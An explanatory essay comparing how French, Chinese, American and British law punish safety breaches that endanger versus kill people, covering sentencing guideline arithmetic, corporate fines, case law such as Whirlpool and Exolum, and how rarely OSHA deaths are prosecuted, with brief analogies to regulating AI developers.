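France has separate offences for endangering and killing someone through a "manifestly deliberate" violation of a particular safety duty. Article 223-1 applies if the breach directly exposes someone to an immediate risk of death or permanent disability, even if nobody is injured. The maximum penalty is one year in prison and a €15,000 fine. If the breach kills someone, article 221-6 raises the maximum to five years and €75,000. Fines for companies can be five times as high. An ordinary negligent killing carries up to three years, so the five-year maximum requires both a death and a deliberate breach.

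A site manager who knowingly sends workers onto a roof without the guard rail that a regulation requires could face a year in prison even if nobody falls. He could face up to three years if a worker falls and cannot work for more than three months, and five if the worker dies. The duty he breaches must be a particular one set by a law or regulation, so breaching a general duty to be careful is not enough.

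Until 2021, China's main workplace accident crime, like the American one, required serious harm. Bird & Bird's *More Severe Criminal Penalties on Safety Production Are Coming in China*, a law firm's note on the draft reform, explains that article 134 applied only when unsafe practices led to casualties or other serious consequences. Chinese courts set the threshold at one death, three serious injuries or a direct loss of one million yuan.

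An amendment that took effect on 1 March 2021, according to China Justice Observer, added an endangerment offence below this crime. It requires a real danger of heavy casualties or other serious consequences, and the maximum is one year in prison. The English text in LexisNexis' *Amendment XI to the Criminal Law of the People's Republic of China* lists three kinds of conduct:

- shutting off or destroying safety equipment, such as alarms and monitors, or falsifying, hiding or destroying the data from it
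- refusing to obey an order to stop work or fix a hazard that could cause a serious accident
- carrying out high-risk work, such as mining or storing dangerous goods, without the required safety approval.

All three have counterparts in AI development. A company could switch off the monitoring of a model, ignore an order to withdraw it, or release it without a required approval. Because the Chinese law specifies the conduct, an inspector can recognise the base breach without waiting for an accident. A court would find it harder to decide whether the danger was real, especially if the model had run for months without hurting anyone.

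## How American sentencing guidelines count death and injury in regulatory crimes

A statute sets the longest sentence a judge may give, but most offenders get less. Federal judges in the United States consult the Sentencing Guidelines, a manual written by the US Sentencing Commission, when they choose a sentence. The manual has its own rules on death and injury, which often differ from those in the statutes. For some regulatory crimes, the recommended sentence rises by years if the offender endangered people, but rises little or no further if someone was killed.

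### From an offence to a range of months

The judge starts with the guideline for the crime. It gives a base offence level and lists facts that add or subtract levels. Other adjustments apply to nearly all crimes. For example, a leading role can add up to four levels, and a guilty plea usually takes off two or three. The judge then places the offender in one of six categories of criminal history, and a table converts the level and the category into a range of months. These are some of the ranges for people with no criminal record:

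| Offence level | Range in months |
|---|---|
| 6 | 0–6 |
| 14 | 15–21 |
| 16 | 21–27 |
| 23 | 46–57 |
| 25 | 57–71 |
| 38 | 235–293 |
| 43 | Life |

Adding six offence levels roughly doubles the sentence, except at the lowest levels, so adding *n* levels multiplies it by about 2^(*n*/6). Two levels add about a quarter, and nine levels nearly triple it.

The Supreme Court made the range advisory in *United States v. Booker* (2005). Judges must calculate and consider it, but may impose any sentence the statute allows. The Guidelines do not cover a first offence of the workplace safety crime.

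### Danger, injury and death in four guidelines

The table shows how four guidelines treat physical harm. Most of its figures come from the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Annotated 2025 Chapter 2 L-X* (2025). The Commission's changes for November 2026 do not affect these rules on physical harm.

| Guideline | Base level | Increase for danger | Increase for actual harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous substances, § 2Q1.2 | 8 | 9 for a substantial likelihood of death or serious injury | None for death or injury |
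| Food, drugs and consumer products, § 2N2.1 | 6 | None | None |
| Product tampering, § 2N1.1 | 25 | None, because the base level already reflects the danger | 2 to 4 for serious injury; a murder guideline for death |
| Fraud, § 2B1.1 | 6 or 7, plus levels for money lost | 2 for a conscious or reckless risk of death or serious injury, and at least level 14 overall | None for death or injury |

The guideline on hazardous substances covers crimes such as dumping toxic waste and shipping dangerous goods illegally. It adds nine levels for danger, and no further levels if someone dies. It also adds four levels if the offence disrupts public utilities, forces a community to evacuate or requires an expensive clean-up.

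The guideline adds two levels for any conviction under the statute on transporting hazardous materials, whether or not anyone was hurt. A death from a release of the material can therefore double the maximum sentence under the statute while barely changing the sentence that the guideline recommends.

In food, drug and consumer product cases, a first offender at level 6 has a guideline range of zero to six months in prison, whether the contaminated food was harmless or killed a customer. If the offence involved fraud, the judge instead uses the fraud guideline, which takes danger into account.

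The product tampering guideline also covers the crime of dangerously adulterating a drug. If inspectors find the drug before anyone takes it, the range is 57 to 71 months before any reductions. If a patient dies, the judge uses the guideline for second-degree murder, at offense level 38, even if the offender did not mean to kill anyone. The range then starts at 235 months, just under the statute's 20-year maximum. A conviction does not require a death, but to get the higher range, prosecutors must persuade the judge that the drug caused one.

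In fraud cases, financial loss affects the sentence far more than danger does. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) raises the offence level by 2 for losses of more than $9,000, and by up to 30 for losses of more than $750 million. If a company sells motorcycle helmets with forged safety certificates and its customers lose $3 million, wire fraud starts at level 7 and the loss adds 16, making 23. The level rises to 25 if the seller knew that the helmets might fail in a crash, which is the same level that would apply if the helmets were safe but the customers had lost $6 million.

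If Congress created a crime of breaking AI safety rules and the Commission wrote no guideline for it, judges would have to use the most similar existing one. Choosing the hazardous-substance guideline would nearly triple the sentence for a company executive whose untested system endangered people, while choosing the food and drug guideline would add nothing.

Judges hardly ever use some increases for danger. In 2026 the Commission deleted 26 of the manual's 298 specific increases and reductions because judges had not applied them in the previous five fiscal years. One of the deleted increases added 11 levels when a pollutant not classed as hazardous created a substantial likelihood of death or serious injury. Others added levels for injuries from tampering with a public water system and for a death in an aircraft hijacking. The Commission explained that judges had rarely used some of the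 guidelines at all, so the lack of use does not show that judges thought danger or death unimportant.

### One offence, with and without a death

Suppose a small workshop owner with no criminal record tips a load of toxic solvent into a ditch without a permit. The maximum sentence is five years. The base offence level is 8. Releasing the solvent once adds four levels, and having no permit adds another four, for a total of 16.

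Since 2023, most offenders with no criminal record have had two levels taken off, but not if the offence resulted in death or serious injury. If the owner is convicted at trial, so that there is no discount for a guilty plea, the possible results are:

| What happens | Calculation | Level | Range in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody is in danger | 8 + 4 + 4 − 2 | 14 | 15–21 |
| A death is substantially likely, but nobody is hurt | 8 + 4 + 4 + 9 − 2 | 23 | 46–57 |
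| A death is substantially likely, and someone dies | 8 + 4 + 4 + 9 | 25 | 57–60 |
| A death is very unlikely, but someone dies | 8 + 4 + 4 | 16 | 21–27 |

The range for level 25 normally runs to 71 months, but the five-year maximum limits it to 60.

The danger alone adds 31 months to the bottom of the range. A death adds another 11 months, but only because the owner loses the discount for first offenders. An owner with a previous conviction that counts towards criminal history would not have had that discount, so the range would be the same whether the victim lived or died.

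The case in the last row may be rare in practice, because a judge may find it hard to believe that a death was unlikely once it has happened. A death could therefore affect the sentence indirectly, by leading the judge to conclude that the danger was substantial.

The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Chapter 2* (2025) sets the offence level for involuntary manslaughter at 12 for criminal negligence and 18 for most reckless killings. At level 18, the range for a first offender is 27 to 33 months. The workshop owner who endangered a neighbour but hurt nobody would therefore have a longer recommended sentence than many people who recklessly killed someone. Knowing endangerment, a more serious crime, starts at level 24, with no increase for a death.

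These comparisons suggest that the Commission set levels separately for different types of crime, without working out one consistent value for a human life to apply across the manual. It left unusual cases to the judge.

### The rules on death that disappeared in 2025

Until November 2025, judges could account for many deaths through departures, which were sentences outside the guideline range for reasons given in the manual. Under § 5K2.1, a judge could go above the range if someone had died. The judge was supposed to consider the offender's state of mind, the number of deaths, and how far the offence level already reflected the risk of injury. Under this policy, a large increase might be appropriate for a crime such as fraud, because its base level did not account for physical danger. Section 5K2.2 allowed a similar increase for serious injuries, depending on their severity and permanence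 and whether the offender had knowingly risked them.

Notes to particular guidelines referred judges to these policies. A note in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Knowing Endangerment Resulting From Mishandling Hazardous or Toxic Substances* (2012), for example, suggested that an increase might be warranted if someone died or was seriously hurt. The note on hazardous substances called for a departure in such cases. A death that added no levels could therefore still have a recognised effect on the sentence.

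The 2025 amendments removed departures almost entirely. Judges used to calculate the range, consider a departure, and then consider the general sentencing factors in section 3553(a) of title 18, such as the seriousness of the offence and the need to deter others. The Federal Docket's *2025 U.S. Sentencing Guidelines Go Into Effect* (2025) explains that judges had often skipped the second step, so the Commission deleted it. When a judge uses the general factors to sentence outside the range, the sentence is called a variance. According to the National Law Review, judges used variances in 32% of sentencings in fiscal year 2024 and departures in 4%.

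Judges may still give a longer sentence because someone died. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Appendix B Part III* says the change was intended to be "outcome neutral" and that deleting the departures did not mean rejecting the reasons behind them. A judge sentencing the workshop owner could therefore reason much as § 5K2.1 recommended and call the result a variance.

The change may still make sentences differ more, because judges no longer have a common text on how to weigh a death. Defendants may also get less warning of a sentence outside the range. Judges had to give notice before departing from the range on a ground that neither side had raised, but the Supreme Court held in *Irizarry v. United States* (2008) that this rule does not apply to variances.

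### Fines for companies

The manual has a separate chapter for companies. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025) sets out a calculation that begins with a base fine, which is the largest of:

- an amount from a table, based on the offence level
- the company's financial gain from the offence
- the financial loss it caused intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.

For offences committed since November 2026, the amounts in the table run from $10,000 at level 6 or below to $200 million at level 38 or above.

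The judge then works out a culpability score. It starts at five and changes as follows:

| Fact about the company | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Managers took part in the offence, condoned it or deliberately ignored it | Up to +5, depending on their seniority and the company's size |
| It had committed similar misconduct before | Up to +2 |
| It broke a court order or the terms of its probation | Up to +2 |
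| It obstructed the investigation | +3 |
| It had an effective programme to prevent and detect crime | −3 |
| It promptly reported itself, cooperated fully and accepted responsibility | −5 |

The score determines two multipliers, which the judge applies to the base fine to get the bottom and top of the range. Suppose two companies each have a base fine of $5 million. The first has 6,000 employees, and a senior executive condoned the offence. Its score is 10, so the multipliers are 2 and 4 and the range is $10 million to $20 million. The second had a good compliance programme and reported itself, and no managers were involved. Its score is below zero, so the multipliers are 0.05 and 0.2 and the range is $250,000 to $1 million. In both cases the statute may set a lower maximum.

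The culpability score does not depend on whether anyone died. Danger can raise the offence level, and with it the base fine. In the helmet example, knowingly risking lives raises the amount in the table from $4 million to $7 million. The judge may also choose a higher fine within the range because the offence took or threatened human life. Until 2025, a separate policy let judges set a fine above the range if the offence caused death or injury, or created a foreseeable risk of either, but the Commission deleted it along with the other departures.

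The larger limitation is that this calculation does not apply to many of the corporate crimes most likely to endanger people, including environmental crimes, product tampering and most food and drug violations that do not involve fraud. For these, the judge sets the fine under the general sentencing law and decides how much weight to give a death. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* reports that courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal year 2025 and used the fine calculation for only 33% of them. Environmental crimes were the most common type, at 37%.

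### Proof to a judge instead of a jury

The judge, not the jury, decides most of the facts that change the offence level, and usually needs to find only that they are more likely than not to be true. *Apprendi* and *Alleyne* do not prevent this, because they apply to facts that change the statutory maximum or minimum sentence.

In the workshop example, the jury has to be sure that the owner dumped toxic waste without a permit. The judge alone then decides whether the dumping created a substantial likelihood of death or serious injury. A judge who is 51% confident that it did must calculate a range starting at 46 months instead of 15. The 51% is the judge's confidence that the likelihood was substantial, not the probability that someone would die. The guideline does not put a number on "substantial", so the judge has to assess whether the danger was great enough.

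This makes danger much easier to prove at sentencing than at trial, but a fact the jury never considered can then triple the sentence.

In 2014 the Supreme Court declined to hear the case of three men whom a jury in Washington, D.C., had convicted of selling small amounts of crack cocaine but acquitted of conspiracy. The judge found that they had taken part in the conspiracy anyway and gave them much longer sentences. Justice Antonin Scalia objected, joined by Justices Clarence Thomas and Ruth Bader Ginsburg. Appeals courts can overturn a sentence that is unreasonably long, and Scalia argued that a fact needed to make a long sentence reasonable is in effect an element of the crime, which a jury must find.

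The Guidelines are advisory, so the judge's finding does not increase the sentence the law allows. The workshop owner could get five years whatever the judge found about the danger. This is the usual reply to the argument from *Apprendi*, and it is a good one, but the unfairness remains. Judges have to start from the recommended range and need a strong justification to go far above it, so the finding is likely to affect how long the owner spends in prison.

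In 2024 the Commission told judges not to count conduct that a federal jury had acquitted the defendant of, with a narrow exception. This would not help the workshop owner, because no jury had considered the danger. The same year, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, made sentence increases easier to prove. In *United States v. Lucas* (2024), it stopped requiring "clear and convincing" evidence, a higher standard than usual, for findings with an extremely large effect on the sentence.

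## British sentencing by the likelihood of harm

In England and Wales, the main workplace safety crimes consist of creating a risk, whether or not anyone is hurt. The Health and Safety at Work Act 1974 requires employers to protect their workers, and anyone else the business might endanger, so far as is reasonably practicable. Failing to do so is a crime, and a company can face an unlimited fine even if no accident follows.

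Since February 2016, judges have set fines for safety offences under a guideline that starts with the harm a breach could have caused and how likely that harm was. If the breach did injure or kill someone, the judge then considers this as a reason to increase the fine.

### A leak that hurt nobody

Exolum runs Britain's main network of fuel pipelines. In December 2016 it found that thieves had drilled into a pipeline in Lincolnshire, sending diesel 30 feet into the air. The company sealed the hole with a temporary clamp. In March 2018, after signs that the clamp might be leaking, Exolum sent workers to dig down to it.

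The pipeline was then carrying petrol, at a pressure that would have forced it through a hole at about 250 miles an hour. Exolum's policy was to lower the pressure and switch to a less flammable fuel whenever it suspected a leak. It did neither before the digging, and it told the workers to carry on even after a manager at the site reported a strong smell of fuel. The workers uncovered a clamp that was dripping like a tap.

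A jury convicted Exolum of endangering its employee and the contractors. The company argued on appeal that the danger was only hypothetical, because the leak was too small to cause a fire or explosion. The Court of Appeal rejected this argument in *Exolum Pipeline System Ltd v Health and Safety Executive* (2024). Prosecutors have to prove a real possibility of danger, and Lady Justice Andrews wrote that it was "pure chance that the leak was not larger". Nobody knew the size of the leak until the workers had exposed it.

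The court reduced the fine from £2.3 million to £1.5 million. Exolum could not have been guilty of the American workplace crime, because nobody died.

The British offence is also easier to prove, because once prosecutors have shown there was a risk, the employer has to show that it did everything reasonably practicable to prevent it.

### How a judge reaches the fine

The judge first decides how blameworthy the company was. The Sentencing Council sets out four levels of culpability:

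- Low: the company made significant efforts that turned out to be inadequate, or its failings were minor and isolated.
- Medium: it had safety systems, but people did not follow them well enough.
- High: it fell far short of the proper standard, for example by ignoring workers' concerns.
- Very high: it broke the law deliberately or flagrantly disregarded it.

The judge then considers how serious the possible harm was. The Sentencing Council's *Individuals*, a companion guideline for sentencing people, defines three levels. Level A covers death, a much shorter life, and disabilities that leave someone dependent on others for basic needs. Level B covers other lasting disabilities and permanent conditions, and level C covers everything else. Combining the level with the likelihood of that harm gives a category from 1, the most serious, to 4:

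| Likelihood of the harm | Level A | Level B | Level C |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Category 1 | Category 2 | Category 3 |
| Medium | Category 2 | Category 3 | Category 4 |
| Low | Category 3 | Category 4 | Category 4 |

The fine can also increase if the breach exposed a number of people to the risk or was a "significant cause" of actual harm. If either applies, the judge must consider moving up a category or substantially up within the range for the same category.

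A significant cause is one that contributed more than minimally to the harm. Prosecutors do not have to prove but-for cause, which American statutes usually require. A victim's carelessness rarely helps the company, because employers must protect workers who are careless in foreseeable ways.

The category does not go up if the actual harm was less serious than the harm risked. If a machine broke a worker's leg but could easily have killed him, the judge has already taken the risk of death into account in setting the category.

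The Sentencing Council's *Health and safety offences, corporate manslaughter and food safety and hygiene offences* (2014), a consultation on the draft guideline, gives the example of a lorry that reverses in a delivery yard with no separate path for pedestrians and crushes a worker to death. Large vehicles move in a small space there, so the likelihood of death is medium, which puts the case in category 2. The missing path is a significant cause of the death, so the case moves up to category 1.

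The judge then takes a starting point for the fine from one of four tables, chosen by the company's annual turnover. The fine can go up for reasons such as cutting costs at the expense of safety, and down for a good safety record. The judge also checks that it is proportionate to the company's finances. An early guilty plea usually reduces the fine by a third.

### How much a death adds

Suppose a company in the top turnover band, £50 million or more, commits a breach with high culpability. If the breach creates a low likelihood of death and nobody is hurt, the starting point is £540,000. If someone dies and the judge moves up one category, the starting point rises to £1.1 million. If death was highly likely but nobody was hurt, the starting point is £2.4 million.

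On these figures, a company that was very likely to kill someone but killed no one would pay more than twice as much as one that caused an unlikely death. American law similarly considers the likelihood of harm in its sentencing guideline for hazardous waste, but not in the workplace safety crime.

The Court of Appeal has since allowed judges to give a death more weight than this. In March 2015 Clive Dalley, a self-employed contractor, was working on fire detectors at a factory near Bristol owned by Whirlpool, the appliance manufacturer. He stood on a raised platform among baskets that hung from an overhead conveyor. A maintenance worker elsewhere in the factory started the conveyor without knowing he was there. A basket knocked the platform over, and Dalley died of his injuries ten days later.

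The trial judge found low culpability and a low likelihood of harm. Whirlpool had a permit system and an exemplary safety record, and staff had walked through the job with Dalley two days earlier. The judge still fined the company £700,000. In *Whirlpool UK Appliances Ltd v R* (2017), Lord Burnett, the Lord Chief Justice, reduced this to £300,000. He reached that figure in five steps:

- Low culpability and a low likelihood of death gave a starting point of £35,000.
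- Dalley's death raised it to about £250,000, the top of the range for the next category.
- Whirlpool's turnover of about £700 million raised it to £500,000.
- The company's good record and remorse lowered it to £450,000.
- Its guilty plea took off a third, leaving £300,000.

The death therefore multiplied the starting point by seven. The table shows what would happen if judges gave a death the same weight at every level of culpability. The figures are for companies in the top turnover band, before any adjustment for very large companies.

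| Culpability | Death unlikely, nobody hurt | Death unlikely but happens: one category up | Death unlikely but happens: *Whirlpool* approach | Death highly likely, nobody hurt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | £35,000 | £100,000 | £250,000 | £300,000 |
| Medium | £300,000 | £600,000 | £1.5 million | £1.3 million |
| High | £540,000 | £1.1 million | £2.9 million | £2.4 million |
| Very high | £1 million | £2 million | £5.25 million | £4 million |

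Except at low culpability, the *Whirlpool* approach would punish the unlikely death more heavily than the near miss, although the starting points suggest the opposite order. Burnett wrote that a death "would justify" going to the top of the next range, but he warned judges not to apply the guideline arithmetically, so a judge who thinks the result too harsh can choose a lower figure. 2 Hare Court's *Whirlpool UK Appliances Ltd v R* (2018), a barristers' note, presents the ruling as a firmer rule than this, a general instruction to go to the top of the next range when a breach causes death.

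### Why the Sentencing Council put risk first

The Sentencing Council's 2014 consultation gave reasons of both principle and practicality for sentencing by the likelihood of harm. If two employers send workers onto equally unsafe roofs, they have committed the same crime, even if one worker falls and the other is caught by a colleague. The Council thought their sentences should differ only somewhat, to recognise what the victim suffered.

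Starting with actual harm would also make some common cases hard to sentence. A worker who breathes in asbestos may not know for years whether it will make him ill, and some accidents have several causes whose effects nobody can separate.

But likelihood is hard to assess too. *Health and Safety offences, corporate manslaughter and food safety and hygiene offences* (2015), a paper for a Sentencing Council meeting, reports that Council members tried the draft method on four imaginary cases. Two members disagreed about the likelihood of harm in three of the cases. The paper warned that judges might also be inconsistent, especially in choosing between medium and high likelihood.

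One member suggested putting cases in the highest level of risk when the harm had actually happened. Every fatal accident would then have counted as highly likely, however improbable it had been. The paper pointed out that this would mix actual harm into the assessment of risk, when the Council had decided to keep the two separate. It suggested asking instead how likely the harm was in "reasonably foreseeable" terms. The current guideline's test of likelihood does not include those words.

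Luck can affect the assessment of risk even when nobody is hurt. In another example from the consultation, an unqualified gas fitter installs a gas fire that leaks. The customer smells gas and contacts the authorities, and an inspector makes the fire safe. The consultation treats the likelihood of a fatal explosion as remote because the leak was found soon. If the customer had been slower to notice, the same bad work could have put the fitter in a higher category.

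### Judging likelihood after an accident

Judges often have to assess the likelihood of harm after someone has been hurt, when it is easy to think the accident was bound to happen. But they cannot ignore the accident, because it is some evidence of how dangerous the work was. Suppose a judge thinks a machine was equally likely to have had a 1% or a 10% chance of injuring someone each year. If it injures someone in its first year, the 10% figure becomes ten times as probable as the 1% figure.

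The same accident can therefore increase the fine twice, first as evidence of the danger and then as actual harm. A judge who gives the accident too much weight as evidence may set the fine far too high.

In one unusual case, the judge had to disregard a fatal accident when sentencing. John Flowers, who worked on power lines for Electricity North West, was clearing ivy from a pole in November 2013 when he sawed through the belt holding him up and fell to his death. A jury acquitted the company of exposing its workers to a material risk and of failing to assess the risks properly. It convicted the company only of failing to plan the work, because a lifting platform should have been ready for him to use.

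The trial judge accepted that these verdicts meant harm had been unlikely, but he found high culpability and fined the company £900,000. In *R v Electricity North West Ltd* (2018), the Court of Appeal put culpability between low and medium and cut the fine to £135,000. It did not increase the fine for Flowers's death or for the company's size.

In most cases the judge has to weigh other evidence about the danger. Green and Tremayne (2020), in *Assessing 'Likelihood of Harm'*, a review by two barristers, describe five appeals in which the company challenged the trial judge's assessment of likelihood:

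| Case | Danger | Main evidence | Trial judge | Court of Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Tata Steel* (2017) | A lathe that cut off part of a worker's finger | 150,000 hours of work without an accident | High | Medium |
| *Diamond Box* (2017) | A machine whose safety covers staff left unscrewed | Seven years without an accident, but staff often reached the moving parts | High | High |
| *Palmer Timber* (2019) | Trucks with a large blind spot in a busy yard | A consultant's warning, and an accident within six weeks | High | High |
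| *Squibb* (2019) | Asbestos in a school | An estimated 90 deaths for every 100,000 people similarly exposed | Medium | Low |
| *Faltec* (2019) | Bacteria that cause Legionnaires' disease, a severe pneumonia | Up to 40 deaths for every 100,000 people exposed | High | Medium |

A long period without an accident can be strong evidence that one was unlikely, but it is not conclusive. Workers at Diamond Box were so often close to dangerous parts that the court called the machine a "serious accident waiting to happen". The judge is also not bound by the two sides' agreement on likelihood. In both *Diamond Box* and *Palmer Timber*, the prosecution and the company had agreed that the likelihood was medium, and the judge was entitled to find that it was high.

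Judges must base their assessment on scientific evidence when there is any, rather than on a general impression. The results are still hard to reconcile. The estimated risk of death in *Squibb* was more than twice the highest estimate in *Faltec*, yet the court called it low in *Squibb* and medium in *Faltec*. In *Faltec*, the court also considered other level A harms, such as organ failure, and the factory's location in a densely populated area.

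About 5,000 people near the Faltec factory may have been exposed. The highest estimate of expected deaths among them was two. Five people caught the disease, and none died. The appeal reduced Faltec's total fine, which also covered an explosion, from £1.6 million to £1.18 million, according to Crimeline's *Faltec Europe Ltd v Health and Safety Executive*.

The number of people exposed would matter even more for AI. If a chatbot's unsafe advice gives each of ten million users a one-in-a-million chance of death, about ten people will die. The likelihood of death is tiny if the judge considers each user separately, but close to certain if the judge considers all users together. The guideline treats the number exposed as a separate reason to increase the fine, which suggests that the judge should assess likelihood for each user. But a single step up the scale might be too small an increase for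 ten expected deaths.

A new AI system would also lack the years of accident-free use that helped Tata Steel, and there might be no reliable estimate of its risk. The developer's tests and warnings from staff might then be the best evidence of how likely harm was, much as the consultant's report was in *Palmer Timber*.

### Fines for very large companies

Before 2016, fines rose very little with a company's size. In its 2014 consultation, the Sentencing Council compared fatal cases of similar culpability. A company with a turnover of about £900 million had paid a fine of £300,000 after a trial, only four times the £75,000 that a company with a turnover of about £1 million would have paid if it had not pleaded guilty.

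The guideline links fines to turnover more closely. For high culpability and category 1 harm, the starting points are:

| Turnover | Starting point |
|---|---|
| Up to £2 million | £160,000 |
| £2 million to £10 million | £250,000 |
| £10 million to £50 million | £950,000 |
| £50 million and over | £2.4 million |

The top turnover band has no upper limit. A fine of £2.4 million is 4.8% of a turnover of £50 million, but 0.06% of a turnover of £4 billion. The guideline therefore let judges go beyond the usual range for "very large" organisations, but it did not define "very large" or give guidance on how far beyond the range to go.

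Judges have used this power unevenly. Tata Steel had a turnover of about £4 billion, and the trial judge accounted for its size by moving up one harm category, which raised the starting point for the fine from £1.1 million to £2.4 million. Northern Gas Networks had a tenth of that turnover, but its judge chose a starting point of £7.5 million, about three times the usual figure. The Court of Appeal upheld the final fine of £5 million, according to the British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences how judges retain considerable discretion*.

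It is also unclear which companies count as very large. The British Safety Council notes that one court treated a housing company with a turnover of £290 million as very large, while another court in the same year treated a company with a turnover of more than £200 million as large. The housing company also had assets of more than £3 billion, which may explain the difference.

The Environment Agency, which prosecutes pollution, asked for clearer guidance in its response to the Sentencing Council's *Miscellaneous amendments* consultation. It objected to wording that implied judges should start from the ranges for ordinary large companies, arguing that a £5 million fine affects a company with a turnover of £200 million far more than one with a turnover of £4 billion.

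The Sentencing Council (2025) changed the guideline from 1 June 2025. Under the old wording, it "may be necessary" for judges to go outside the range for a very large company. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, judges "should consider" doing so under the new wording. The Council still set no turnover threshold.

*Big fines may be getting bigger* (2025), a barrister's article from Pump Court, concludes that courts are now expected to exceed the old ranges. This may be an overstatement, since a judge can consider a higher fine and decide against it. But the change makes it harder to treat the table's highest figure, £10 million, as a limit. That is about nine hours of sales for a company with a turnover of £10 billion.

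### Recent fines and cases without an injury

The British Safety Council's *Sentencing for health and safety offences*, written by two solicitors, describes a "sharp and consistent increase" in fines since the guideline began. Its examples include a £2.3 million fine for BAM Nuttall, a construction company, after an employee drowned in a river. These examples are some of the largest recent fines, so they show little about how the typical fine has changed. The Council had predicted that fines would rise mainly for serious offences by larger companies and change little for small ones.

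The Health and Safety Executive, the national workplace safety regulator, brought 216 prosecutions in 2022/23 and won convictions in 94% of them. It had brought 290 the year before. These totals do not show how many cases involved someone being hurt. Local councils also prosecute some safety offences.

Some prosecutions begin with a danger or a near miss. Jewson, a chain of builders' merchants, was fined £400,000 after inspectors found damaged asbestos at one of its branches. David Lloyd Leisure, which runs health clubs, had to pay £330,000 over what the solicitors call a near miss in 2016, when a child was found in the water at one of its clubs.

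A three-year-old boy later died in the pool at another David Lloyd club, where a 17-year-old lifeguard was expected to watch 50 swimmers. In August 2023 a court fined the company £2.55 million, nearly eight times the fine for the near miss. The death does not explain the whole difference, because this time the company had a previous fine and admitted exposing members to risks from September 2015 to April 2022.

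An inspector can discover a danger before it hurts anyone, but an accident is much harder to miss. Accidents may therefore have more influence on which companies are prosecuted than the definition of the offence suggests.

### Directors, managers and workers

Individuals as well as companies can be guilty of these offences. A director or manager is liable if the company committed the offence with their consent or connivance, or through their neglect. Workers must take reasonable care of themselves and others. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, whether or not anyone is hurt.

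The Sentencing Council bases an individual's culpability on state of mind. Someone who sees a risk and takes it anyway has high culpability, and someone who is merely careless has medium culpability. The starting points for a risk of death are:

| What happens | Careless | Knowingly takes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Death unlikely, nobody hurt | Fine of 4 weeks' income | Fine of 6 weeks' income |
| Death unlikely but happens: one category up | Fine of 6 weeks' income | 26 weeks in prison |
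| Death highly likely, nobody hurt | 26 weeks in prison | 1 year in prison |

Judges can suspend these prison sentences, so an offender might not go to prison. In 2013, before the guideline, 61% of cases against individuals ended in a fine.

The American workplace crime did not cover Patrick Doig, a manager, because he was not the employer. A manager like him could be guilty in Britain. If he had knowingly sent workers into a tunnel that was likely to explode, the starting point for his sentence would be a year in prison, even if the tunnel never exploded.

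## How often these crimes are prosecuted and what they deter

American federal prosecutors have brought 144 cases over workers' deaths since Congress passed the Occupational Safety and Health Act in 1970. The British workplace safety regulator brought 216 prosecutions in 2022/23 alone. The American figure comes from the 2026 report of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American trade unions, as summarised in EHS Today's *Workplace Death, Injury Rates Still Too High*. The comparison is rough, because some British cases involve no injury and American states also prosecute under their own laws, but federal prosecutions for workers' deaths are clearly rare.

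### From deaths to charges

*When Workers Die* (2003), a New York Times investigation by David Barstow, counted 1,242 cases between 1982 and 2002 in which OSHA concluded that workers had died because of an employer's wilful violations. OSHA declined to seek prosecution in 93% of them. According to ISHN's *AFL-CIO takes aim at OSHA* (2005), only 16 convictions since 1982 had led to jail time, or about one for every 78 of the 1,242 cases.

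Between 1970 and 2013 federal prosecutors brought 88 cases, and the people convicted served a total of 100 months in jail, according to the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation. That is little more than a month per case. Prosecutions have since become more common. The National Law Review counted 115 by 2022, and the AFL-CIO's newest figure of 144 implies four or five cases a year since 2013, compared with two a year before. *OSHA Steps Up Prosecution of Safety Violations* (EHS Today, 2022) called the increase a "resurgence".

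It may not last. The AFL-CIO reported in April 2026 that the current administration had made no criminal referrals under the Act. Cases take years to reach sentencing, so courts are still dealing with older deaths. In May 2026, for example, a Massachusetts concrete company received probation for a death in 2023. The Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse, a research group at Syracuse University, lists only two prosecutions in fiscal year 2026 under this section of the U.S. Code, which also covers false safety records.

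Some common comparisons exaggerate how rarely these crimes are prosecuted. A speaker at a 2008 U.S. Senate hearing (*Senate Hearing 110-895*) compared 10 prosecutions with the 10,000 deaths that OSHA had investigated in five years. Most of those deaths did not involve a wilful violation, so there was no federal crime to prosecute. Democrats on the Senate's labour committee made a fairer comparison in a report that year, which the journalist Ashley Johnson summarises in *'Woefully insufficient'*. They found 237 eligible fatal cases from 2003 to 2008. OSHA referred 50 of them to the Justice Department, which prosecuted 10. Each agency dropped about four-fifths of the cases that reached it, and 4% of the eligible cases ended in a prosecution.

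### Why there are so few

Many cases end in a settlement before anyone considers a charge. Patrick Walters, a 22-year-old plumber's apprentice in Ohio, died in June 2002 when an unsupported trench collapsed on him. His employer, Moeves Plumbing, had lost another worker, Clint Daley, in the same way 13 years earlier. Two weeks before Walters died, an OSHA inspector found two of Walters's colleagues in an inadequately protected 15-foot trench and interviewed Walters, according to EHS Today's *NY Times Articles Show Lack of Criminal Prosecutions* (2003).

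OSHA cited the company for a wilful violation and proposed a penalty of $90,000. It then agreed to accept $54,000 and to call the violation "unclassified", a category that does not exist in the Act. Without a wilful violation, prosecution was unlikely. *When Workers Die* found that OSHA had downgraded 202 fatal cases in this way since 1990.

Bailey and Yohay (2004), two lawyers who represent employers, defend these settlements in *The New York Times Series on OSHA*. They explain that a company will pay most of the proposed penalty to avoid the word "wilful", which would help the victim's family sue, and that OSHA often gets safety improvements it could not have won in court. This argument is reasonable if the company keeps its promises, but Moeves had promised the same kind of training and safety meetings after Daley's death and had largely stopped providing them by the time Walters died.

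When OSHA wants a prosecution, the file goes from a local office to a regional one, then to the Labor Department's lawyers, and often to OSHA's national leadership. Former officials told the New York Times that their superiors valued the number of inspections and citations, which a long criminal investigation does not increase.

The law itself also limits prosecutions. Patricia Smith, then the Labor Department's chief lawyer, told Johnson that federal prosecutors often refuse these cases because the crime is just a misdemeanour and normally applies only to the company. The crime requires a death, which rules out many other cases, including some of the easiest to prove, in which inspectors find an obvious danger and the workers are alive to testify about it.

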